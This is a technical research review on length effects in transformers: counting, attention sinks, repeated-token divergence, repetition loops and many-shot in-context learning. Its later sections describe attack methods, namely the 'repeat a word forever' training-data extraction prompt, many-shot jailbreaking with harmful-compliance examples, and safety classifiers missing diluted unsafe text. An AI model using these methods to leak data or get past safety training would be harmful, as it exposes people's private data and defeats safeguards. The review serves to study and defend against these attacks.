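The difference comes from the spacing between the numbers. Sixteen numbers drawn from 1 to 256 are about 15 apart on average, but 128 numbers from the same range are only about 2 apart. To write the next number, a one-stage model attends to several candidates just above the current one, and later parts of the network choose among them. At eight times the training length, its attention spread over 8.7 candidates on average, compared with 3.1 in the first layer of a two-stage model. In two-stage models, the first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit for its search.

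Testing the one-stage models on 16 consecutive numbers could have exposed their failure without longer lists. This case is so rare in random data that ordinary accuracy tests miss it.

Changing the scale of the initial weights is a simple repair. With equal initial scales in both layers, 26% of models learned the two-stage method. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.010 to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to zero. But when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, models that used one attention layer did better on longer lists than models that used the two-stage method.

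These experiments show that perfect accuracy at the training length does not reveal which algorithm a model has learned, but they do not show that counters divide into the same two types, because the sorting task required no counting. Gatmiry and colleagues left out duplicates, so the model could sort by repeatedly finding the next larger number. With duplicates, it would have had to track how many copies it had written. A list of identical items also has no direct counterpart to the crowding of values.

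Chang and Bisk's results suggest that luck matters in counting too. With one number per position, their best four-layer transformer scored 84% on the shifted-start task, but the median of the five runs was 31%. The median run was still perfect on sequences of the training length.

### Which causes appear in pretrained models

Dilution is the failure with the strongest evidence in pretrained models. Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B to find the maximum of a list and found that its attention spread out as the list grew. On about 4,000 tokens of code, the difference between a head's highest and lowest attention scores averaged 5.7. With that difference, no single token can receive more than about 7% of the attention. The largest difference was 14.8, enough for a head to keep half its attention on one token among 2.6 million, so some heads can stay focused at any practical length. The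 improvement in Llama-3-8B is evidence that attention scaling and position encodings limit a pretrained model, although the repair changed both at once.

Unfamiliar positions also harm pretrained models, as the masking experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B showed for retrieval. The explanation of why training selects relative or absolute rules and the evidence that models cannot count past the largest count in training both come from experiments on small transformers.

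The evidence on counting in pretrained models is mostly descriptive. Shan and colleagues asked Ministral 3 8B to count the records in texts of different lengths without reasoning. When there were five records, it was right for 73% of texts with 1,000 tokens and 17% of texts with 20,000. They also found that neighbouring counts became harder to tell apart in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B as the number of records grew, mainly because the average representations of those counts moved closer together. This resembles the crowding that softmax produces in the simplest counters, but the measurements do not identify the cause.

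Researchers have shown the growing weight errors and the competing sorting algorithms only in networks with one or a few layers, trained on a single task. No study tested whether any of the repairs to pretrained models restored an accurate count.

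## Why does repeating one token many times change a model's behaviour?

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text, even though the task should not require a count, because the next word is always the same. Researchers call this failure repeated-token divergence. Much of the unrelated text made no sense, but a small part reproduced the model's training data word for word, including people's contact details.

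Nasr and colleagues could not see the token probabilities of gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model, so they measured those of a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. After about 250 repetitions, the probability of repeating the word once more fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. This happened only with single-token words; for words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions. Llama-1-7B also stopped repeating the word, but it did not produce training data.

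ChatGPT later began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. A rule like this can block the request without changing how the model handles repetition. Two years later, Google still found the failure in its own models. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes 3,750 prompts based on 125 single-token characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two smaller Gemini 2.0 models. When the models diverged, only about 0.2% of the text matched training data, and much of that was boilerplate code or web content.

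Losing track of the number of repetitions is a milder failure, because the model produces a few items too many or too few but does not switch to unrelated text. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 models, became less reliable at copying a series of repeated words as the series grew longer.

### A false first token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, link divergence to the attention sink at the start of a text. They traced how Llama-2-7B creates this sink:

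1. Heads in the first attention layer mainly attend to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token of a text has no other token to attend to, because of the causal mask, so it gives all its attention to itself. The resulting output marks it as the first token. One unit in the next MLP separates first tokens from later ones perfectly.
2. In the second layer, two MLP units respond to this mark and add very large values to the residual stream at that position. Yona and colleagues call them sink neurons.
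3. Heads in later layers give the enlarged position a large share of their attention.

A long run of one token sets off the same steps. A token near the end of the run can attend to thousands of positions, but nearly all of them hold the same token, so the first layer's output is close to what it would be if the token attended only to itself. The sink neurons respond, and later heads give many of the repeated tokens the attention that normally goes to the first token in the sequence.

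Nasr and colleagues had already suspected that a model may treat a repeated token like the special marker that separates unrelated documents in its training data. Models learn that the text before this marker is irrelevant to what follows, so the model may then ignore the instruction to repeat a word. Nasr and colleagues found that the last-layer queries of repeated tokens in Llama-1-7B became similar to the query of the start-of-text marker. But Yona and colleagues could not explain how the sinks lead to the release of training data.

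### How the rest of the prompt loses influence

Suppose a prompt has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token, and a head gives each ordinary token $w$ times the weight of a copy. The ordinary tokens, or prefix, then receive the share

$$s = \frac{kw}{kw + n}.$$

The copies all have the same value vector $v$, so the head's output is a fraction $s$ of the prefix's average value plus a fraction $1-s$ of $v$. A token alone in a text would give exactly $v$. With five prefix tokens that each weigh as much as 20 copies, the prefix share falls as follows:

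| Copies $n$ | Prefix share $s$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

Yona and colleagues prove that the output at the last copy always converges to the output for a single copy on its own. In one layer, the difference is at most a constant times $k e^{\delta}/n$, where $\delta$ depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. Later layers can enlarge a small difference only by a limited factor, so the network's final output also converges. The result covers rotary encodings because they change queries and keys but not values.

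The theorem does not give the number of copies a real model needs. If $\delta$ is 10, $e^{\delta}$ is about 22,000, and the bound is weak until there are far more copies than that. Yona and colleagues therefore measured the convergence in Llama-2. They placed up to 500 copies of a word after a start marker and a short prefix, and the output of the first attention layer moved close to the output for the word alone.

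This account also suggests why repeating longer words does not cause divergence, which Nasr and colleagues could not explain. If the repeated word has two tokens, the average approaches a mixture of two different value vectors. Neither token alone would produce that mixture, so the first layer's output does not come to resemble its output for a token in first position.

### Removing and repairing the sink

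When Yona and colleagues set the sink neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, the very large activations shrank both at the start marker and in runs of 1,200 repeated tokens, so the same neurons enlarge the activations in both cases. The team found similar neurons in three other models, although the number of repetitions needed to create a sink varied widely.

Their patch leaves the sink neurons active only at the first token. At every later position, it replaces each sink neuron's activation with its value at the second token of the prompt, which is normally low. They then used five standard benchmarks to test whether the patch damaged other abilities.

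| Model | Repetitions needed for a sink | Change in benchmark scores after the patch, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 450 | −1.8 to +0.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | −0.2 to +1.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | −1.1 to −0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | not reported |

The patch's side effects are small, though all five of Mistral's scores fell slightly. The evidence that the patch restores correct repetition is weaker because it consists of individual examples. Yona and colleagues also found that repeating some words, such as "dust", did not create sinks in Llama-2, and that the way the first layer marks the first token was specific to Llama-2. Some combinations of different tokens can also activate the sink neurons, so filtering out repeated words would not remove the weakness.

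Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the central idea more directly by forcing the sixteenth token of ordinary text, with no start marker, to attend only to itself in every layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads whose average attention to this token exceeded 30% rose from 0.1% to 74%. It rose to about 50% in Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Changing the rotary position of the first token's key had little effect, so the sink does not seem to depend on that position number.

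They then repeated one token 64 times, again without a start marker. Very large activations appeared at every position in Llama-3.2-3B, even though attention was spread over the whole run. When a different token was in second or third place, the large activations appeared before it and subsided after it. The large activations therefore depend on whether the head's output mixes different values, and a token can avoid this mixing even when it attends to other tokens. The result was consistent in three of the five models but weaker and more dependent on the choice of tokens in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B.

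*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) also traces sinks to the averaging of values. Averages vary less than single values, so the first token's output, which is not averaged, stands out, and a few MLP units amplify the difference. Li, Jiang and colleagues too created sinks at arbitrary positions, in one experiment by changing the attention mask and in another by increasing the variance of chosen tokens.

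### When one more repetition makes no difference

Yona and colleagues' theorem compares a long run with a single token. Barbero and colleagues had earlier proved that the final representations of a run and of the same run with one more copy of the token become arbitrarily similar as the run grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. They call this representational collapse.

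Limited precision makes the collapse happen sooner. Many models use bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. Suppose a head encodes a count as $n/(n+1)$, as in the simplest counter with a boundary token. Then 18/19 and 19/20 both round to 243/256, so this number no longer distinguishes a count of 18 from 19. A real model has many heads and dimensions, so it can distinguish larger counts.

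Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, to count the ones in a sequence of ones. At about 50 ones, adding another changed the last layer's representation by little more than the precision of the number format. With mixed digits, the representations became this similar only at greater lengths. When the task was to copy a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations distinct. The lists in Dai and Fan's tests also had separators, which may help explain how some models counted hundreds of items.

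Collapse can prevent a model from detecting even a change of symbol. Gemini 1.5 had to give the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the string was about 300 digits long. A hint to check carefully improved its answers considerably, so the information about the final zero had not disappeared entirely.

Collapse and divergence both follow from averaging over identical tokens, but they are different failures. A model whose representations have collapsed cannot stop after exactly 500 copies, because it represents 499 and 500 copies the same way. With collapse alone, it could still repeat the word forever. Divergence also requires some part of the network, such as the sink neurons, to respond to the run as if it were the start of a text.

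### Loops in ordinary text

In everyday use, models more often have the opposite problem and repeat themselves when they shouldn't. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes tight loops, in which a model repeats a short phrase word for word, from lists in which the model gives the same answer for several entries. Looping became less severe as models and their training data improved, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that severe looping has returned with reasoning models.

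Repetition in a prompt makes a model more likely to continue the repetition. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes a model that received a prompt repeating the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" many times. The probabilities of the sentence's tokens rose quickly with each repetition, then levelled off at high values.

Induction heads can produce this pattern. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term for attention heads that continue a sequence by looking up an earlier occurrence of it. A head in an earlier layer first records, at each position, which token came before. If the current token is "peaceful", the induction head attends to positions right after an earlier "peaceful". The token there is "place", so the head raises the probability that "place" comes next.

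Every repetition adds another match. Suppose the text before the loop has 200 tokens, the repeated sentence has ten, and a matching token receives 50 times the weight of any other. After $m$ copies, the matching tokens together receive

$$\frac{50m}{50m + 9m + 200}$$

of the attention. This is 19% after one copy, 31% after two, 63% after ten and never more than 85%. The head pushes harder for the next word of the loop as the copies accumulate, until its influence levels off.

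In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) compared induction heads with repetition neurons, which are MLP units that become more active once a text starts to loop. To find these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged each unit's activation over the 30 tokens before and after a loop began. They then switched off neurons or heads at the start of loops in 100 generated texts.

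Switching off repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced repetition by up to 40%. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads also reduced it sharply, but switching off more heads made it rise again, and switching off random heads helped somewhat. On five tasks that required the model to recognize a pattern from ten examples, recall for the pattern fell by 38 to 68 percentage points without the late neurons and by 53 to 77 without the induction heads. Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers also reduced repetition, but lowered recall by only 2 to 7 points.

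Removing the late neurons and the heads together lowered recall by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues suggest a chain in which induction heads detect the repetition and then activate the neurons. But if the heads acted only through these neurons, removing either group completely would do as much damage as removing both. The result fits at least as well with the heads and neurons acting through partly independent routes, although each intervention may have removed only part of a chain.

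A common remedy for looping is a penalty that lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, but it can also suppress repetition that a text needs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that a moderate penalty reduced looping in several cases, but a stronger one ruined one model's ability to write code. In 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust programming task, the model kept writing until it reached the maximum length, and its syntax became increasingly broken.

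### Prompted and spontaneous repetition

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether a model works the same way when it falls into a loop on its own as when it continues a loop in its prompt. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and always chose the most probable next token. About 82% of the continuations ended in a loop. For each loop, they made a second prompt that showed the repeated passage twice. Both prompts led to the same output, so any internal difference had to come from how the model arrived at it.

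| | Spontaneous loop | Prompted loop |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the next token | high from the first cycle | low at first, then rising steeply |
| Attention heads | most contribute a little | a few contribute strongly, and some oppose the loop |
| Random choice among likely tokens | the model often loops on different words | the model usually keeps the same loop |

Two heads contributed in both cases. In spontaneous loops, they became fully active only at the second cycle, once the text contained two identical passages. A loop may therefore start for some other reason, before the heads that copy repeated text become fully active. The apparent threshold at two repetitions doesn't require counting, because an induction head needs only an earlier occurrence to copy.

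The difference in confidence partly reflects how Mahaut and Franzon chose the prompts. They kept natural prompts only if they led to loops, while the baseline for prompted loops was a single copy of the passage, which might not lead to a loop. They also measured what each head's output favoured without removing any heads, so the results do not show that the two kinds of loop depend on different heads. The two kinds of loop looked more alike in a much smaller Pythia model.

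Loops may also come from the training data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on more repetitive text produce more repetition, and that repeated training data damages induction heads. The data may therefore cause loops partly through its effect on these heads, and it remains unclear how much the data and the heads each contribute across different models.

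### Is a counter necessary?

A model's behaviour can change suddenly after a certain number of repetitions when an MLP unit applies a fixed cut-off to a gradually changing average. In the prompt whose prefix weighs as much as 100 copies, a unit that turns on as the prefix's share of attention falls from 12% to 8% would stay off for the first 733 copies and be fully on by 1,150. An experimenter who tested only 500 and 1,500 copies would find a clear switch, although no part of the network stores the number of copies.

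The switch depends on the ratio between the copies and the prefix. If the prefix weighs twice as much, the midpoint of the switch moves from 900 copies to 1,800. A model that switched at a fixed count would do so at 900 copies in both cases. Researchers could therefore test whether a model counts copies by changing the prefix while keeping the run of copies the same.

Kiya and colleagues' runs of identical tokens come close to this test because they have no prefix. In Llama-3.2-3B, the large activations were present from the first position, so they did not depend on reaching a certain number of copies. This is good evidence that sinks do not need a counter, although the experiment measured activations, not whether the model's text diverged.

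The point at which a model stops repeating a token is, by itself, weak evidence that repetition changed its behaviour. If the chance of stopping were a constant 0.3% at every token, half of all runs would still end within 231 tokens. Nasr and colleagues' measurements rule out a constant chance for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because the probability of continuing fell steeply as the run grew. The measurements do not show whether the model responded to the number of copies, the length of the text or the prompt's shrinking share of that text.

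Some models carry a running count through a list, as Dai and Fan showed by transplanting activations in gpt-oss-20b. Such a count could also influence when a model diverges. Testing this would require changing the count while keeping the prefix's share of attention the same, which none of these studies of divergence did.

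## Why can many examples in a prompt change behaviour abruptly?

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For instance, given a few English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next word. Many-shot learning uses dozens or hundreds of examples. The examples all differ, unlike the copies in a run of one token, but they share a pattern that the model can continue.

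That pattern may conflict with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) reports that five examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, while 256 examples consistently led it to comply.

The curve behind this apparent jump is smooth. If $P$ is the probability of the unwanted response after $n$ examples, the average of $-\ln P$ follows a power law:

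$$-\ln P \approx C n^{-\alpha} + K .$$

$C$ sets the starting point, $\alpha$ sets how fast the examples take effect, and $K$ is a floor. With $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the typical probability is 1% after five examples, 8% after 16, 29% after 64 and 54% after 256.

Harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, gave curves of the same form. This is some evidence that the same mechanism produces both effects, and if it does, blocking one could damage the other. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a larger $\alpha$ and so needed fewer examples. Anil and colleagues showed that two simplified models of induction heads produce power laws, but they did not test whether real models work this way.

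### How a smooth sum becomes a switch

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains the switch with Bayesian inference, in which evidence gradually shifts the odds between two hypotheses. The hypotheses here are that the text calls for the behaviour in the examples and that it calls for the model's default behaviour. The log odds of a behaviour with probability $p$ are $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is zero at 50%.

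Before any examples, the log odds have some value $b$, which is very negative for behaviour that training has suppressed. Each example then adds evidence. If every example added the same amount, the total would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. But the power law implies that later examples add less. If the $n$th example adds an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the total grows roughly as $N^{1-\alpha}$:

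$$\text{log odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. With $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, the log odds are $-6 + \sqrt{N}$.

| Examples $N$ | Log odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 81 | 3 | 95% |
| 256 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The first nine examples add 3 to the log odds but raise the probability by only about 5 percentage points. The next 27 also add 3 to the log odds, and they raise the probability by 45 points.

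As with long runs of one token, a model can switch like this without a counter. The switch happens where the accumulated evidence cancels the starting value. Even at that point, one more example raises the probability only from 50% to 52%.

### Steering moves the switch

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without examples, through activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream. To find the vector, Bigelow and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations for one kind of answer from those for the opposite kind. They then added $m$ times this difference at one layer. If the model represents the behaviour along this direction, steering should shift the log odds by a constant amount, whatever the prompt:

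$$\text{log odds} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at the transition point:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

In the example above, the transition occurs at 36 examples without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds moves it to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 moves it to 64.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that models normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the models answered yes or no to statements that a person with that trait might endorse or reject. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements, so a model could not succeed by always agreeing. The prompts had up to 128 examples, and the researchers tried 33 steering strengths. They fitted the formula to the results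 at some strengths within the range where steering worked normally, then used it to predict behaviour at others.

| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for transition points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The larger Llama-3.1-70B switched after only a few examples, and the formula again reached a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.96 on a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

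These results are strong, but the held-out data differed from the training data only in steering strength, so they do not show whether the formula can predict the transition for a new persona or model. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than single answers. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards 50%, even after many examples. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

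### Other curves fit almost as well

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had derived a different curve from similar assumptions. Suppose a prompt could come from either of two tasks, with starting probabilities $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$. If the tasks give each example the probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, the odds in favour of the first task after $n$ examples are

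$$\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}\left(\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right)^{kn},$$

where $k$ measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The predicted probability of the next example is the average of $P_+$ and $P_-$, weighted by these odds.

If the odds of a behaviour start at 1 to 1,000 and double with every example, they are about even after ten examples. Training that cuts the starting odds by another factor of 1,000 delays this point by only ten examples.

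In this formula, the log odds grow in proportion to $n$, not as $N^{1-\alpha}$. Arora and colleagues compared this Bayesian formula with two power laws and a logistic curve. On small transformers trained on artificial data, all four fitted the full results about equally well. When they fitted only the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error, at 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the simple power law.

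On seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most differences were not statistically significant. A good fit therefore does not show that a model carries out Bayesian inference, and Arora and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### What changes inside the model

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a gradual change in the activations. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples of harmful compliance before the same harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token. They plotted these activations along the two directions in which ordinary harmful and harmless prompts varied most.

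In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations moved steadily from the region of harmful prompts to that of harmless ones as the number of examples grew. One would expect this if a gradual internal change produced the switch in behaviour, but the plots do not show that the drift causes the model to comply. More examples also make the prompt longer, so one cannot tell from the drift alone what the activations respond to.

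Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as temporary fine-tuning, in which reading an example affects the model much like a small training step on it. Their derivation relies on an approximation for small changes, but the drift they observed moved the activations from one region to another.

Better causal evidence comes from a harmless task. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words that traced a random path through a hidden map, either a grid or a ring of 16 words. To predict the next word, the model has to learn which words are neighbours. Earlier work had found that its accuracy rises sharply once the sequence is long enough. Some researchers attribute this rise to induction heads that copy earlier steps, while others think the model infers the whole map.

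When Kowalyshyn and colleagues replaced the last token's activations in a late layer with those from a sequence on the other map, the model's preference switched almost completely to that map's neighbours. Adding the average difference between the two maps' activations moved the preference about 45% of the way, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore uses an internal signal for which map the sequence comes from. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying both contribute.

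They also mixed the two maps in one text and found that the grid transition came later as the share of ring steps rose. They interpret this as competition between two hypotheses. But at a given length, a text with more ring steps has fewer grid steps, which could delay the transition without any competition.

*Stories in Space* (2026) reports that models also follow smooth internal paths as they read ordinary stories, and that steering can change these paths.

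### Number, proportion, order or content?

Adding harmful examples to a prompt increases their number, usually makes the prompt longer, and may also increase their share of it. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated some of these effects by adding harmless examples, in which an assistant helpfully answers an ordinary request. They measured how often four models complied with 1,404 harmful requests.

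The first experiment varied the share of harmful examples while keeping the total number fixed. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, so the total number of examples cannot explain the results. The share would have made no difference if the examples had taught only that the assistant complies. gpt-oss-20b rarely complied in any condition.

They then fixed the number of harmful examples and placed more and more harmless ones before them. In a separate test, they changed the order of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples.

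| Model | Effect of more harmless examples on compliance | Rise in compliance when harmful examples come last instead of first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | lower | 19 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | lower | 35 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | no clear effect | 13 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | slightly higher | little change |

In Gemma, adding 31 harmless examples roughly halves the fitted odds of compliance. These examples also make the prompt longer, so length alone cannot explain compliance in Gemma or Llama here. In OLMo, the number of harmful examples seems to matter more than their share.

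Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples strengthen the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant. These examples might also draw attention away from the harmful ones, but that would not explain why OLMo shows no such effect. Training also appears to matter, since an earlier version of OLMo complied more often after harmless examples, and this effect disappeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

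*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found instead that compliance in Llama and Qwen models depended more on context length than on the number or content of the examples. The two studies used different prompts, and no experiment has yet reconciled their results.

Neither Bayesian formula accounts for the effect of order, because both give the same total whatever order the examples come in. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over random selections of examples that all showed the same behaviour, so they could not have detected an advantage for the most recent kind of example.

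Chen and colleagues found an even larger effect of position. With 32 harmful examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 63.5% of harmful requests. Adding a single refusal example reduced this to 58.0% at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. At the end, one refusal outweighed 32 examples of compliance, so the examples did not all carry similar weight. However, that refusal came after the request, so its effect may not be due to recency alone.

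The content and presentation of the examples also matter. Anil and colleagues found that examples of discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests involving deception, while examples from a wide range of other topics did. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in susceptible models, harmful answers in a prompt led to bad behaviour on unrelated questions when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented the same number of harmful answers as evidence to consult.

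### Do defences change the starting point or the slope?

A defence can raise the starting point $C$ of the power law, reduce the exponent $\alpha$ or raise the floor $K$. With $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the unwanted response reaches a typical probability of 54% at 256 examples. Doubling $C$ increases the number of examples needed to reach that probability to 1,024, while halving $\alpha$ increases it to 65,536. Raising $K$ to 5 keeps the typical probability below 0.7% for any number of examples.

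Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the starting point but did not reduce the exponent. The same was true when they trained models to respond safely to prompts with up to ten harmful examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of this research, concludes that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak". Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning: the tuned model started with a lower probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back.

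Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained 8 to 65 bad examples followed by a proper response. After this training, adding more bad examples no longer made the bad response more likely in three of their four tests. In the fourth, the slope was flatter but not zero, and they estimate the model would start to fail at about 256 examples. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

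The range of training examples may explain the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested on up to 48, almost entirely within their training range. Their result shows that training can flatten the curve over the lengths used in training, but not that the curve stays flat for longer prompts.

Other defences change the prompt. With 205 harmful examples, Claude 2.0 complied with 61% of requests in one category. Placing examples of refusals at the start reduced this only to 54%, which fits the weak effect of position that Chen and colleagues found at the start. Written warnings before and after the prompt reduced compliance to 2%. We cannot tell from a result at one length whether a defence changed the starting point or the slope.

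Chen and colleagues tested their single refusal at several prompt lengths. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number of examples increased from 32 to 256. With the refusal at the end, compliance stayed at about 4% or less in all four models they tested across this range, and scores on ordinary tasks fell by less than one point. This is good evidence that compliance stays nearly flat up to 256 examples when the refusal is included, but it doesn't show what happens with more examples.

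### What short tests miss

Two models that behave identically without examples can switch after very different numbers of examples. Suppose both start at log odds of −6, but the strength of the evidence, $\gamma$, is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the first switches at 36 examples and the second at 3,600. After five examples, the probabilities of the unwanted behaviour are 2.3% and 0.3%, so a test of 20 requests would probably find no failures in either model.

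Measuring probabilities instead of counting failures lets an evaluator see a trend while failures are still rare. But the evaluator still has to choose a curve to extend the trend to longer prompts. In Arora and colleagues' artificial data, some curves fitted the full results almost equally well, but their errors differed by more than a factor of two when they were fitted only to the first part of those results.

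*LongGuard* (2026) tests how text length affects safety classifiers, which are models that check text for unsafe content. With harmless text surrounding an unsafe passage, the classifiers caught 76% of unsafe cases at about 250 tokens but only 25% at 32,000. When the unsafe passage was repeated throughout the text instead, the share fell only from about 85% to 68%. Dilution by harmless text therefore accounts for most of the loss, though repetition also gives a classifier more chances to notice the passage.

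Refusals can also become more common in long contexts. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that AI agents' refusal rates rose or fell unpredictably as the context grew, while their task performance had dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens. A higher refusal rate in such a test may not mean that a model has become safer.

Examples can affect a model's response even when it refuses. When Dai and Patel began every example answer with "Answer:", Llama-3.1-8B copied this opening in 87% of its refusals. Gemma-4-31B almost never copied an opening phrase from the examples when it refused, but often did when it complied.
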